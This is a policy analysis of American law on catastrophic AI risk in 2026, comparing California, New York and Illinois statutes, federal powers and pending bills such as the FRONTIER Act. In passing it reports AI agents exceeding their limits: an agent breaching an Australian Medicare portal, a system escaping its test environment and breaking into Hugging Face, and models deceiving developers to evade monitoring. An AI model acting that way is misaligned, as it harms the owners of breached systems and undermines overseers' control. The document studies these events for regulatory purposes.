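As of December 2026, American law on catastrophic AI risk consists of three state statutes and federal powers, most of which Congress created for other purposes. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027, although Illinois won't require safety frameworks or audits until 2028.

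### Three state laws from one template

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define catastrophic risk, frontier models and critical safety incidents almost exactly as California does. All three laws use the same threshold of 10^26 computing operations, which counts later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Most of their duties apply only to large developers, meaning those with over $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue.

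The revenue test leaves a gap for well-funded companies with little revenue. A company that raised $5 billion from investors and trained a model above the computing threshold, but sold nothing, would have to publish a short report when it released a model, and report serious incidents. It would not need a safety framework, and it could use the model internally without telling any state about the risks. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the revenue figure at $100 million, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, but this company would have fallen below that figure too.

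A large developer's framework must describe how the company identifies dangerous capabilities, what it does when it finds them, how it uses outside experts, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of internal use. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. It must also publish a summary of its risk assessments before or when it releases a model. It may redact trade secrets and security details, but it must explain the redactions where it safely can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

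Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes this approach as starting with structured transparency and building evidence for later regulation. The three laws differ mostly in deadlines, penalties and checks.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
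| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief |
| Who receives them | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None | Yes |
| Independent audit | Optional | Optional | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
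| Power to write detailed rules | Only to recognise federal reporting rules | Yes | None stated |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |

The incident deadlines differ in when they start as well as in length. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers a critical safety incident, so a company that is still investigating could argue that it has not discovered one yet. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred.

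California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may warn the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken a law. Large developers must also let them report anonymously within the company and send them monthly updates. In California, if an employee shows that a protected warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

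The protection doesn't cover an engineer outside the safety team who comes across the same danger, though older state laws may help. A drafting error in Illinois's act could also expose whistleblowers. The act exempts employee reports "made under Section 30" from public records requests, but the whistleblower rules are in Section 20. New York's act has no whistleblower section, but since 2022 the state's general labour law has protected employees who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

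Illinois's audit is the largest addition to the template. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the notable difference from the other two laws. The auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer, and its payment may not depend on its findings. It gets access to unredacted documents, examines the company's internal controls and reports whether the company has substantially complied with the act. But the audit does not directly test whether the framework is good enough, so a company that promised little and kept its promise could pass. The state is entitled only to a redacted copy of the auditor's report.

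All three laws reserve their main fines for large developers. A smaller frontier developer must report a critical safety incident, but none of the acts sets a civil penalty for failing to do so. The fines are small for a large company. A $3 million penalty is 0.015 per cent of $20 billion in annual revenue, though several violations could each bring a fine.

None of the laws sets a minimum level of safety, requires developers to have a licence based on safety, or gives victims a new right to sue. They also put no duties on the cloud companies that rent out computing power, though CSIS notes that California's vetoed SB 1047 would have put duties on them.

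### What older federal powers add

The Commerce Department has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The restrictions make it harder for a foreign developer to train a dangerous model or for a thief to run stolen weights at scale, but the executive branch can easily loosen them. In January 2026 the department began to consider licences for Nvidia's H200 chip case by case, after presuming that it would refuse them. An earlier rule would have required licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models to many countries, but the department abandoned it in May 2025, days before companies had to comply.

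Biosecurity law deals mostly with materials and people. Laboratories must register before they hold any of several dozen listed pathogens and toxins, and anyone who makes a biological weapon can go to prison for life. Rules on synthetic DNA are weaker. A 2024 federal framework required researchers with federal funding to buy only from sellers that screened their orders and customers, but it did not apply to private buyers using private money. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, and they missed the deadline. None of these rules governs what help an AI model may give.

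The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about hacking threats with each other and the government. Sharing is voluntary, so the law does not oblige AI developers to report anything. Congress let it lapse for about six weeks in late 2025 before reviving it for a short period, and Bullock still described it as expiring in July 2026. A 2022 statute ordered the federal cybersecurity agency to write a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report serious attacks within 72 hours. The agency missed its October 2025 deadline, and the duty to report would fall on the victim of an attack, not on the developer whose model carried it out.

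Federal experts test some models before release. According to CSIS, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department. A June 2026 executive order added a programme, led by the National Security Agency, to evaluate the hacking abilities of frontier models. Both schemes are voluntary, and no official can block the release of a model that does badly.

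Ordinary liability law applies to every developer, large or small. People harmed by a model can sue for negligence or for a defective product. In May 2025, for example, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with her suit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over her son's death. The threat of such suits gives companies a reason to be careful. But liability is weakest for the largest disasters, because victims would struggle to prove what caused an engineered outbreak, and a developer could not pay for damage beyond its assets.

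### The functions against the risks

The table below shows which of the seven functions of an adequate law are covered for each of five risks. A cell is "covered" if binding law performs the function for large developers, "partly" if a law or voluntary scheme performs some of it, and "empty" if no law provides a dependable duty or power. The table includes the provisions that take effect in 2027 and 2028.

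| Function | Biological misuse | Cyber misuse | Loss of control | Theft of weights | Internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what developers do | Partly: published risk summaries, incident reports only after harm | Partly: published risk summaries, voluntary threat sharing | Partly: report due if a model deceives its developer in a dangerous way | Partly: report due only after death or injury | Covered: regular risk summaries, quarterly by default |
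| Safety standard | Partly: developer's own framework, registration of pathogen laboratories | Partly: developer's own framework | Partly: developer's own framework | Partly: developer's own security practices | Partly: developer's own framework |
| Independent checking | Partly: voluntary federal tests, Illinois audits | Partly: voluntary federal tests, Illinois audits | Partly: Illinois audits | Partly: Illinois audits | Partly: Illinois audits |
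| Power to stop a model | Partly: export orders can cut off foreign users | Partly: export orders, as in June 2026 | Empty: export orders govern access, not a model's conduct | Empty: nobody can delay a model until its weights are secure | Empty: nobody can order a company to stop using its own model |
| Penalties | Partly: prison for weapon makers, small fines for developers | Partly: hacking law requires a person's intent | Partly: small fines, lawsuits after harm | Partly: prison for thieves, small fines for developers | Partly: small fines for breaking the framework |
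| Emergency response | Partly: public health powers, but no AI duty to warn before harm | Partly: federal help for victims | Partly: 24-hour alert in some cases, no agency assigned to contain a model | Partly: FBI can investigate, but usually no duty to call it | Partly: 24-hour alert in some cases |
| Reach across borders | Partly: chip controls, limits on foreign users | Partly: chip controls, limits on foreign users | Empty: no binding agreement on containing a model | Partly: chip controls, prosecution of thieves within reach | Empty: no access to foreign developers' internal models |

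Only one of the 35 cells is covered and five are empty. These counts depend on judgement, because "partly" includes both a binding audit and a small fine for a missing document. A stricter assessment would leave more cells empty and could reasonably downgrade the covered one, since the company writes the summaries itself.

The CSIS comparison also matched laws to risks, and its results look more reassuring. Every American bill it examined covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control, and most also covered loss of control. But CSIS compared which dangers the bills name, and a law can name a danger without giving anyone the power to prevent it.

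The 24-hour alert in the state laws shows the difference, because it applies only when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The laws count only four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- someone gains access to, changes or steals a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
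- loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury; or
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Suppose a developer's staff notice that a user has spent weeks getting the model's help with growing a pathogen and plans to release it on Friday. Nobody has been hurt yet and the model hasn't deceived its developer, so on a literal reading of the law, no critical safety incident has occurred and the developer doesn't have to alert the authorities. Almost any company would call the FBI anyway, but a legal duty is meant for the company that hesitates because it is unsure, embarrassed or afraid of being sued.

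The state laws have a similar gap for theft of model weights. If a foreign intelligence service copied a frontier model, the developer would have to report it only once the theft had led to death or injury. California's whistleblower chapter uses a wider definition that includes thefts causing only loss of property (Public.Law, *Labor Code section 1107*). This definition extends the chapter's protection to more employees, but it doesn't require the company to report such a theft.

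### Who could stop a model?

The largest gap in the table is the power to stop a model, which legislators have repeatedly backed away from creating. After the veto of SB 1047, a draft of SB 53 would have required developers to disclose whether they could shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee stressed that developers would not have to keep that ability. The final statute does not require the disclosure either.

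A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's names, offices, owners and contact details, and neither act lets officials reject it because a model is dangerous, so the requirement does not work as a safety licence. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, about 0.07 per cent of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

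The export control directive of June 2026 was far more forceful. Bullock writes that in practice it made Anthropic withdraw public access to Fable entirely, and criticises the government for using improvised and possibly unlawful authority without due process for the company. The same power would do little about a model that only American citizens used. A state attorney general could instead ask a court to stop a model as a public nuisance, but would need convincing evidence of the danger, and the developer holds most of that evidence.

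Giving officials this power is risky because they could block a harmless model by mistake, or use the power to punish a company they disliked. But the June directive suggests that officials can stop a model even if legislators refuse to act. Without a statute, they have to improvise, and their decisions aren't subject to the evidence requirements, time limits and right of appeal that a statute could include. They also have no dependable way to act when the danger is within the country.

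### Models that stay inside the company

The state laws cover some risks from models that developers use internally. A large developer's framework must explain how the company manages the risk that such a model will get around oversight. The company must also review its safety assessments before using a model extensively inside the business.

Suppose a company finishes training a model in January and uses it for nine months to help design its successor. California's SB 53 doesn't require the company to publish a transparency report, because it hasn't released the model to anyone. By default, the state's Office of Emergency Services would receive about three confidential summaries of whatever risk assessments the company had made. SB 53 gives the office no power to demand the underlying test results, inspect the company or order it to stop using the model. The act expressly requires the office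 to review incident reports, but not the summaries.

It is also unclear what a California official could do after reading a worrying summary of internal use. The text of the state's law in AGORA allows the office and the attorney general to send incident reports and employees' warnings to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies, but it does not mention the internal-use summaries. New York's act lets its office pass these summaries to other government bodies. A California official might therefore need legal advice before sending an alarming summary to the federal government, which a New York official could do at once.

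The Illinois audit will help from 2028, because the auditor can check whether the company followed its own rules on internal use. But yearly audits are slow enough that a developer could train a model, use it to build a better one and retire it before the next audit.

### The Medicare portal breach

In June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI breached an Australian government portal holding Medicare data. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, and the prime minister later described its direct effects as minor. A government should be able to learn from a warning like this, in which an AI system got into someone else's computers without causing a disaster.

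California's law was the only one of the three in force at the time, and on the publicly known facts it probably did not require a report. There are no known deaths, bodily injuries or thefts of model weights, and a loss of medical privacy does not count as bodily injury. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks, but minor effects fall far short of its threshold for deaths, injuries or damage.

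OpenAI would also have had to report the incident if the agent had deceived it by hiding its actions to escape monitoring, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. But an agent can break into an outside system without deceiving its developer. The law also excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it, so the answer could depend on whether OpenAI was running such a test when the agent acted.

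New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so the answer would have been the same if their laws had been in force. The table shows what would have happened if the breach had met the definition.

| Law | Who would have received the report | Deadline | Duty to tell Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days from discovery | None |
| New York RAISE Act, if in force | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours from reasonable belief | None |
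| Illinois SB 315, if in force | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours from reasonable belief | None |

If OpenAI had discovered a reportable breach on June 15, for example, it would have had to tell California by June 30, but the Australian government might not have been told. Forwarding reports is optional in all three states, and the lists of bodies to which California and Illinois officials may forward them do not include foreign governments. New York's office may forward reports to "other governmental entities", which might include the Australian government.

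The act would have protected a member of OpenAI's safety staff who reported the breach to California's attorney general, provided they reasonably believed it revealed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. That protection would not have covered a report to the Australian government.

Legislators could fix most of this with a narrow amendment requiring developers to report when their models gain serious unauthorised access to an outside system, and to tell the victim. There are only a few frontier developers, and they could report minor cases in a short monthly list, so officials don't need a high threshold to avoid being overwhelmed by trivial reports. The draft Great American AI Act would drop the requirement of actual harm, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, but it would also drop the category for deceptive models.

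### Can the states make these laws work?

State laws on catastrophic risk have not so far subjected developers to the fifty conflicting sets of rules that opponents of state regulation often warn about. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they amount to a national compliance standard in practice. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) likewise describes the Illinois law as building towards a state-led national standard.

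The statutes largely support this view. A developer that reports within 72 hours, writes a detailed framework and hires an auditor can satisfy most of the rules in all three states. It still has to file separate forms with different offices, but that is a modest burden for a company with over $500 million in revenue. All three states can also accept reporting under an equivalent federal standard, so a good federal law could remove much of the duplication without displacing the state laws.

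The drawback of uniformity is that three states that copy one definition of a critical safety incident will all miss the same incidents. The Medicare breach fell outside all three definitions for the same reasons. Laws that differ can protect against one another's mistakes, as the Clean Air Act did when a court weakened the chemicals law.

Bullock also argues that states lack the staff and experience to run technical regulation of companies mostly based elsewhere. Illinois will require audits under "generally accepted auditing standards", but the act doesn't explicitly empower the state's agency to define those standards for frontier AI. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so auditors may compete by being lenient. Bullock thinks the audit provisions are well designed but doubts the state's capacity to administer them.

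The criticism is strongest for Illinois and weaker for New York. New York's financial regulator already supervises large banks and insurers and has enforced its own cybersecurity rules since 2017. The RAISE Act lets it write rules, ask for more information and charge large developers for the programme's costs, so the new office needn't depend on the state's general budget. Illinois can also charge developers for its costs. These fees can pay for engineers, but they won't settle how far one state may regulate a company in another, and Bullock expects practical and constitutional limits on what New York can do.

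Federal agencies have more experience than state ones, but the EPA's record on industrial chemicals showed that experience doesn't guarantee results. Bullock acknowledges that Howard Lutnick, whose Commerce Department would run the proposed federal scheme, has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns. A small state office that is willing to enforce its law may do more good than a large federal department that isn't.

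Evidence on compliance is still thin. The clearest example of weak compliance is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Bullock judges that xAI satisfies California's law with a "barebones" framework that describes its safety practices only in general terms, and sees no realistic way to make the company provide as much detail as its competitors. New York's act may work better because it requires developers to describe their practices "in detail" and lets the office add requirements, but this won't be clear until the office tries to enforce that wording.

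A related problem is that companies can benefit from ambiguities in rules they write themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken California's law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that the framework required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently over long periods, and that its wording had been unclear. Still, the Midas Project could check OpenAI's conduct against the framework only because it had been published.

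California at least has a secure portal, linked from Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page, where developers and the public can report incidents and developers can submit their internal-use summaries. The reports are exempt from public records requests. The first public account of them is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, and the statute allows it to contain only anonymised and combined information. New York's first account is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. If California reports no critical safety incidents for 2026, readers will not be able to tell whether developers had a safe year, failed to report, or had incidents like the Medicare breach that the law doesn't count.

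## Did the AI alarms of 2026 produce a broad federal law?

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a broad law on catastrophic AI risk, but the alarms of that year had changed the debate in Washington. In 2025 the leading federal proposal was to stop states from regulating AI, with no federal rules to replace theirs. By the end of 2026, members of both parties and the head of a leading AI company wanted federal officials to have the power to stop a dangerous model.

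### The failed ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senate rules limit budget bills to taxes and spending, so Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Many Republican governors and state attorneys general still objected. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main Senate sponsor, and then abandoned it. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the ban.

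Supporters failed to get a similar ban into the annual defence bill that autumn, so in December President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered burdensome. He also directed officials to draft a federal law that would override state laws. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and six months later states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

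Congress had enacted very little AI legislation. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list updated in June, includes only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, which deals with nonconsensual sexual images. After the 99 to 1 vote, anyone who wanted to override state safety laws had good reason to offer federal rules in exchange.

### The alarms and the president's responses

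Bullock traces the change in the administration's attitude to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. For months before that, officials had dismissed national security risks from AI and had mostly tried to override state safety laws. In the first week of June, Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to submit frontier models for a voluntary 30-day review. On June 12 the government went further and issued an export control directive that led Anthropic to withdraw its Fable 5 model from the public.

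In July an OpenAI system escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face reported the intrusion, and OpenAI published its own account five days later. That week, in a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a House member backing a new AI bill called the intrusion "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development.

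Most of the autumn alarms were about earlier events. The Australian government learned of the Medicare portal breach in September. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning publicly that AI could cause human extinction. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, also left his company and publicly called its culture "broken".

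Trump's position kept shifting. On September 14 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. Three weeks later he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence. In November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails if the United States kept up with China, according to Reuters. He then told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

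The November elections made a broad law easier to pass by giving Democrats a Senate majority from January 2027. Democrats would still need four Republicans to end a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill.

### From 269 pages to 74

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published their draft Great American AI Act on June 4, with 269 pages, four titles and 45 sections. They argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the country needed one clear national framework, and wrote that many people were asking whether the law could keep up. A safety group said the draft did too little to counter the "dangers of advanced AI", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

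On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the part on frontier safety as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists two more Republicans and two more Democrats as supporters. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is 74 pages long, has nine sections, and sorts developers into three tiers.

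| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Report on each new model, report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also has over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly audit, report on internal use, register |
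| Very large frontier developer | Also has over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Also hire a licensed organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

The spending test covers some companies that the state laws largely miss. A developer with $20 million in annual revenue that spends $400 million a year on AI is far below the states' revenue threshold of $500 million, but counts as large under the bill. A developer with no revenue does not count as large, however much it spends, because a company must also meet a revenue test. Like the state laws, the bill therefore largely misses such companies, though it would let officials fine them for failing to report a serious incident.

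The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Only Congress could correct the more dangerous kind of policy drift, in which better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing power than the threshold.

### Two kinds of audit

The yearly audit for large developers resembles the one in Illinois, which a company with a weak framework could pass. Very large developers would face a harder test, in which an independent verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department would judge at least every six months whether the company's framework and practices were adequate. The organisation would have access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The company would have 14 days to explain what it would do about any recommendations, and the organisation would then have seven days to give its opinion of the answer. The bill does not expressly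 require the company to carry out the recommendations.

A company's measures are adequate under the bill if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, with each weighted by its likelihood and size. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a pandemic that kills 10 million people, which is an expected toll of 1,000 deaths. If the model is also likely to speed up medical research and save 2,000 lives, it could pass. The bill sets no maximum chance of catastrophe. Estimates of the risk and the benefits would be highly uncertain, and developers would have an incentive to be optimistic about the benefits.

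Verification organisations would be almost immune from lawsuits. A victim could sue one only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would have to prove the misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity might persuade cautious firms to take the work, but it also removes a reason to be careful. To keep them careful, the bill relies on the threat of losing a licence. Commerce would have to revoke an organisation's licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the organisation had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

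### Reports within 72 hours, and orders to stop

The bill would require developers to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, down from 15 days in the June draft. Theft of model weights and "loss of control" would both count even if nobody had been hurt, which would fill two gaps in the state laws. The bill doesn't define loss of control. An escape from a test environment probably qualifies, but a developer could argue that it had contained the system in time. The bill wouldn't give Commerce the power to demand documents after receiving a report.

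The emergency powers were new in July. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1:

- The developer could apply for a hearing until March 11.
- If it applied on that day, the Secretary would have to decide by April 10, and would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.
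- The order would lapse on April 15 unless the Secretary replaced it with a final one.
- A final order issued on April 15 would last until July 14, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at that time.

The developer could challenge a final order in federal court in Washington. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so deliberately could go to prison for up to ten years. The power would cover models that a company used only internally, which no state law covers.

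But the threshold is high. The Secretary would need to find a present or impending catastrophic risk, a term the bill defines almost exactly as California does. A model that had merely deceived the people monitoring it might not qualify. Only the verification organisations would have a duty to alert the Secretary to an imminent risk, and they would assess only the very large developers. The bill would not oblige the Secretary to act on an alert.

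The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This provision looks like a response to the June 12 directive, which gave Anthropic no hearing. It might not prevent another such directive, because it applies only when catastrophic risk is a substantial part of the reason for a restriction, and a president could say that an export order rested on foreign policy or on foreigners' access to technology.

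### What the states would lose

For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws on developing AI models. The FRONTIER Act would override less, but it has no expiry date. It would stop states from imposing their own rules on developers about disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Those are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists all three laws as ones the bill would override. The bill's text bars only "new substantive obligations", so a state might still argue in court that the duties it already imposes survive.

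As worded, the bill would let states require a particular safety measure, such as the ability to shut a model down. But states could not require developers to report on that measure or have it audited, so they would struggle to know whether developers had complied.

The bill's timing could also leave a gap between state and federal rules. If the president signed it on March 1, 2027, the limits on state law would apply at once. Commerce would have until August 28 to set up incident reporting, and large developers would not need a federal framework until March 1, 2028. The bill does not keep state duties in force until the federal ones begin. The limits on state law would also remain if a court struck down the federal disclosure rules, for example on free speech grounds.

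### What separating the bill gained and lost

Separating the safety rules let the sponsors go from a draft to an introduced bill in seven weeks. In that time they added the emergency powers, shortened the reporting deadline and narrowed the bill's effect on the states. Members could vote on frontier safety without taking a position on workforce training or data centres.

The bill omits the draft's whistleblower protections. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation complained in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report a violation. The bill would let any member of the public report a safety incident confidentially, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee who did. California's whistleblower protections might survive, because the bill overrides state rules on reports by developers but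 not on reports by their employees.

The shorter bill also provides no money. Developers' fees would pay for the federal register, but not for the engineers and lawyers Commerce would need to license auditors or defend an emergency order. According to DLA Piper, the June draft would have written the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's existing testing body, into law. The shorter bill relies instead on a new Under Secretary, whom the Secretary would choose.

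Splitting the draft also removed provisions that could be traded for votes. The larger draft included other members' bills on fraud, education and energy efficiency, which gave those members a reason to vote for it.

### The rival plans

Senators were negotiating a different approach in September. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were considering letting the Secretary of Commerce demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Developers would have had to satisfy an official instead of a standard they had written themselves. Stan reported that the plan would also have overridden state laws.

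In October, Politico published a bill Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The Next Web, in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), reported that safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only after showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, in wording Anthropic later called "not precise enough".

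Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further the next month in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed mandatory risk assessments, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He still opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would suit it.

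On November 19, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, with civil penalties and emergency powers against dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy, a Republican, wanted to leave room for Utah's own safeguards, so the dispute over state power does not simply follow party lines.

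| Proposal | Outside checks | Power to stop a model | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act, June draft | Licensed organisations for large developers | None | Overrides laws on model development for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Yearly audits, licensed organisations for very large developers | Secretary of Commerce, reviewable in court | Overrides three subjects, with no expiry |
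| Senate negotiators' plan, September | Secretary of Commerce could demand proof of reasonable care | Yes | Overrides state AI laws |
| Anthropic's leaked bill, October | Unlicensed evaluators | Only after persuading a court | Overrides some laws |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November | Outside review | Emergency powers | States may be stricter |

All but the June draft include some power to stop a model. They differ most on what happens to the states.

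### How far the bills got

None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee in the summer of 2026 had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, who had backed the FRONTIER Act from the start, had hoped a committee would amend and vote on it that month. After the break-in at Hugging Face, he also wanted to add rules on containing AI systems to the bill, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*.

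Senate negotiators ran short of time before the November elections. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week. Six days later, Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that the chance to act before the elections was "essentially shut", though a few senators were still trying. On October 7, Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a separate set of principles that included federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Cantwell would normally become the committee's chair when Democrats take control in January, so her principles may matter more in 2027.

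By late November, the two main House proposals still lacked final texts. Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on November 19, the same day the SAFE AI Act outline was released, and promised that the full bill would follow, according to Targeted News Service. The sponsors had only weeks left before this Congress ends in January.

Congress passes a defence bill every year, which offered another route. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, filed an amendment to the Senate's version, according to the Congressional Record. The amendment concerned collaboration against "adversarial threats and AI security risks". Its definitions refer to antitrust law, which can discourage competing companies from cooperating even on safety. The Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", meaning that senators had not yet adopted it but could take it up later. Even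 if it became law, it would be another narrow measure.

### 2026 against the record of past disasters

Congress clearly had a drafted bill, one of the five conditions that seemed to help broad laws pass after earlier disasters. It had several, which can cause delay when each group of sponsors prefers its own.

The cause of the July incident was fairly easy to understand, and a law could address it. One company had lost control of its own system, and another had suffered a break-in. But the best-known AI incidents of 2026 caused no known deaths, unlike the poisonings of 1937 or the Bhopal gas leak, so the public had no victims to picture.

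A federal safety law had strong organised support. On September 16, a coalition including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and the Institute for Family Studies asked Senate leaders for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. The letter, published by ARI (2026), also asked Congress to let states go further than federal law. That request gave supporters a reason to oppose a bill that blocked stricter state laws, even if it contained most of what they wanted.

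Industry was more supportive than it had been after the *Deepwater Horizon* spill or the East Palestine derailment. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk all supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown, according to Axios. But an executive can support a slowdown in principle and still resist a particular audit, and opponents of a patchwork of state laws wanted any federal rules to replace them. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argued in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* that a federal framework would help consumers and industry only if it replaced state rules. The coalition that wrote to the Senate had asked for the opposite. The same dispute had already blocked a general privacy law for years.

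The fifth condition, that the executive has no quick remedy, was not met. Officials had a review programme, export controls and a task force, so anyone who wanted to delay legislation could say that the government was already acting. This probably took some pressure off Congress. Yet Obernolte and Trahan published their draft in the same week as the June executive order, and added the emergency powers after the export directive. The directive also gave developers a reason to want a statute, which would at least provide evidence rules and a hearing.

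Early activity in Congress doesn't prove that the pressure lasted, as the failure of the rail safety bill after East Palestine showed. But the executive measures of 2026 were weaker than the powers agencies used in that case, because the reviews were voluntary and the directive's legal basis was doubtful. Executive action was therefore probably a smaller obstacle than the dispute over state law, the election calendar and the lack of visible victims, though we can't know what Congress would have done without the June order.

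It is also too early to conclude that the alarms failed to produce a broad law. Most of the broad laws that followed earlier disasters took about eight months or more to pass, and eight months after the July break-in is March 2027. Congress has missed the chance to act in 2026 but could still pass a law in response to that year's events.

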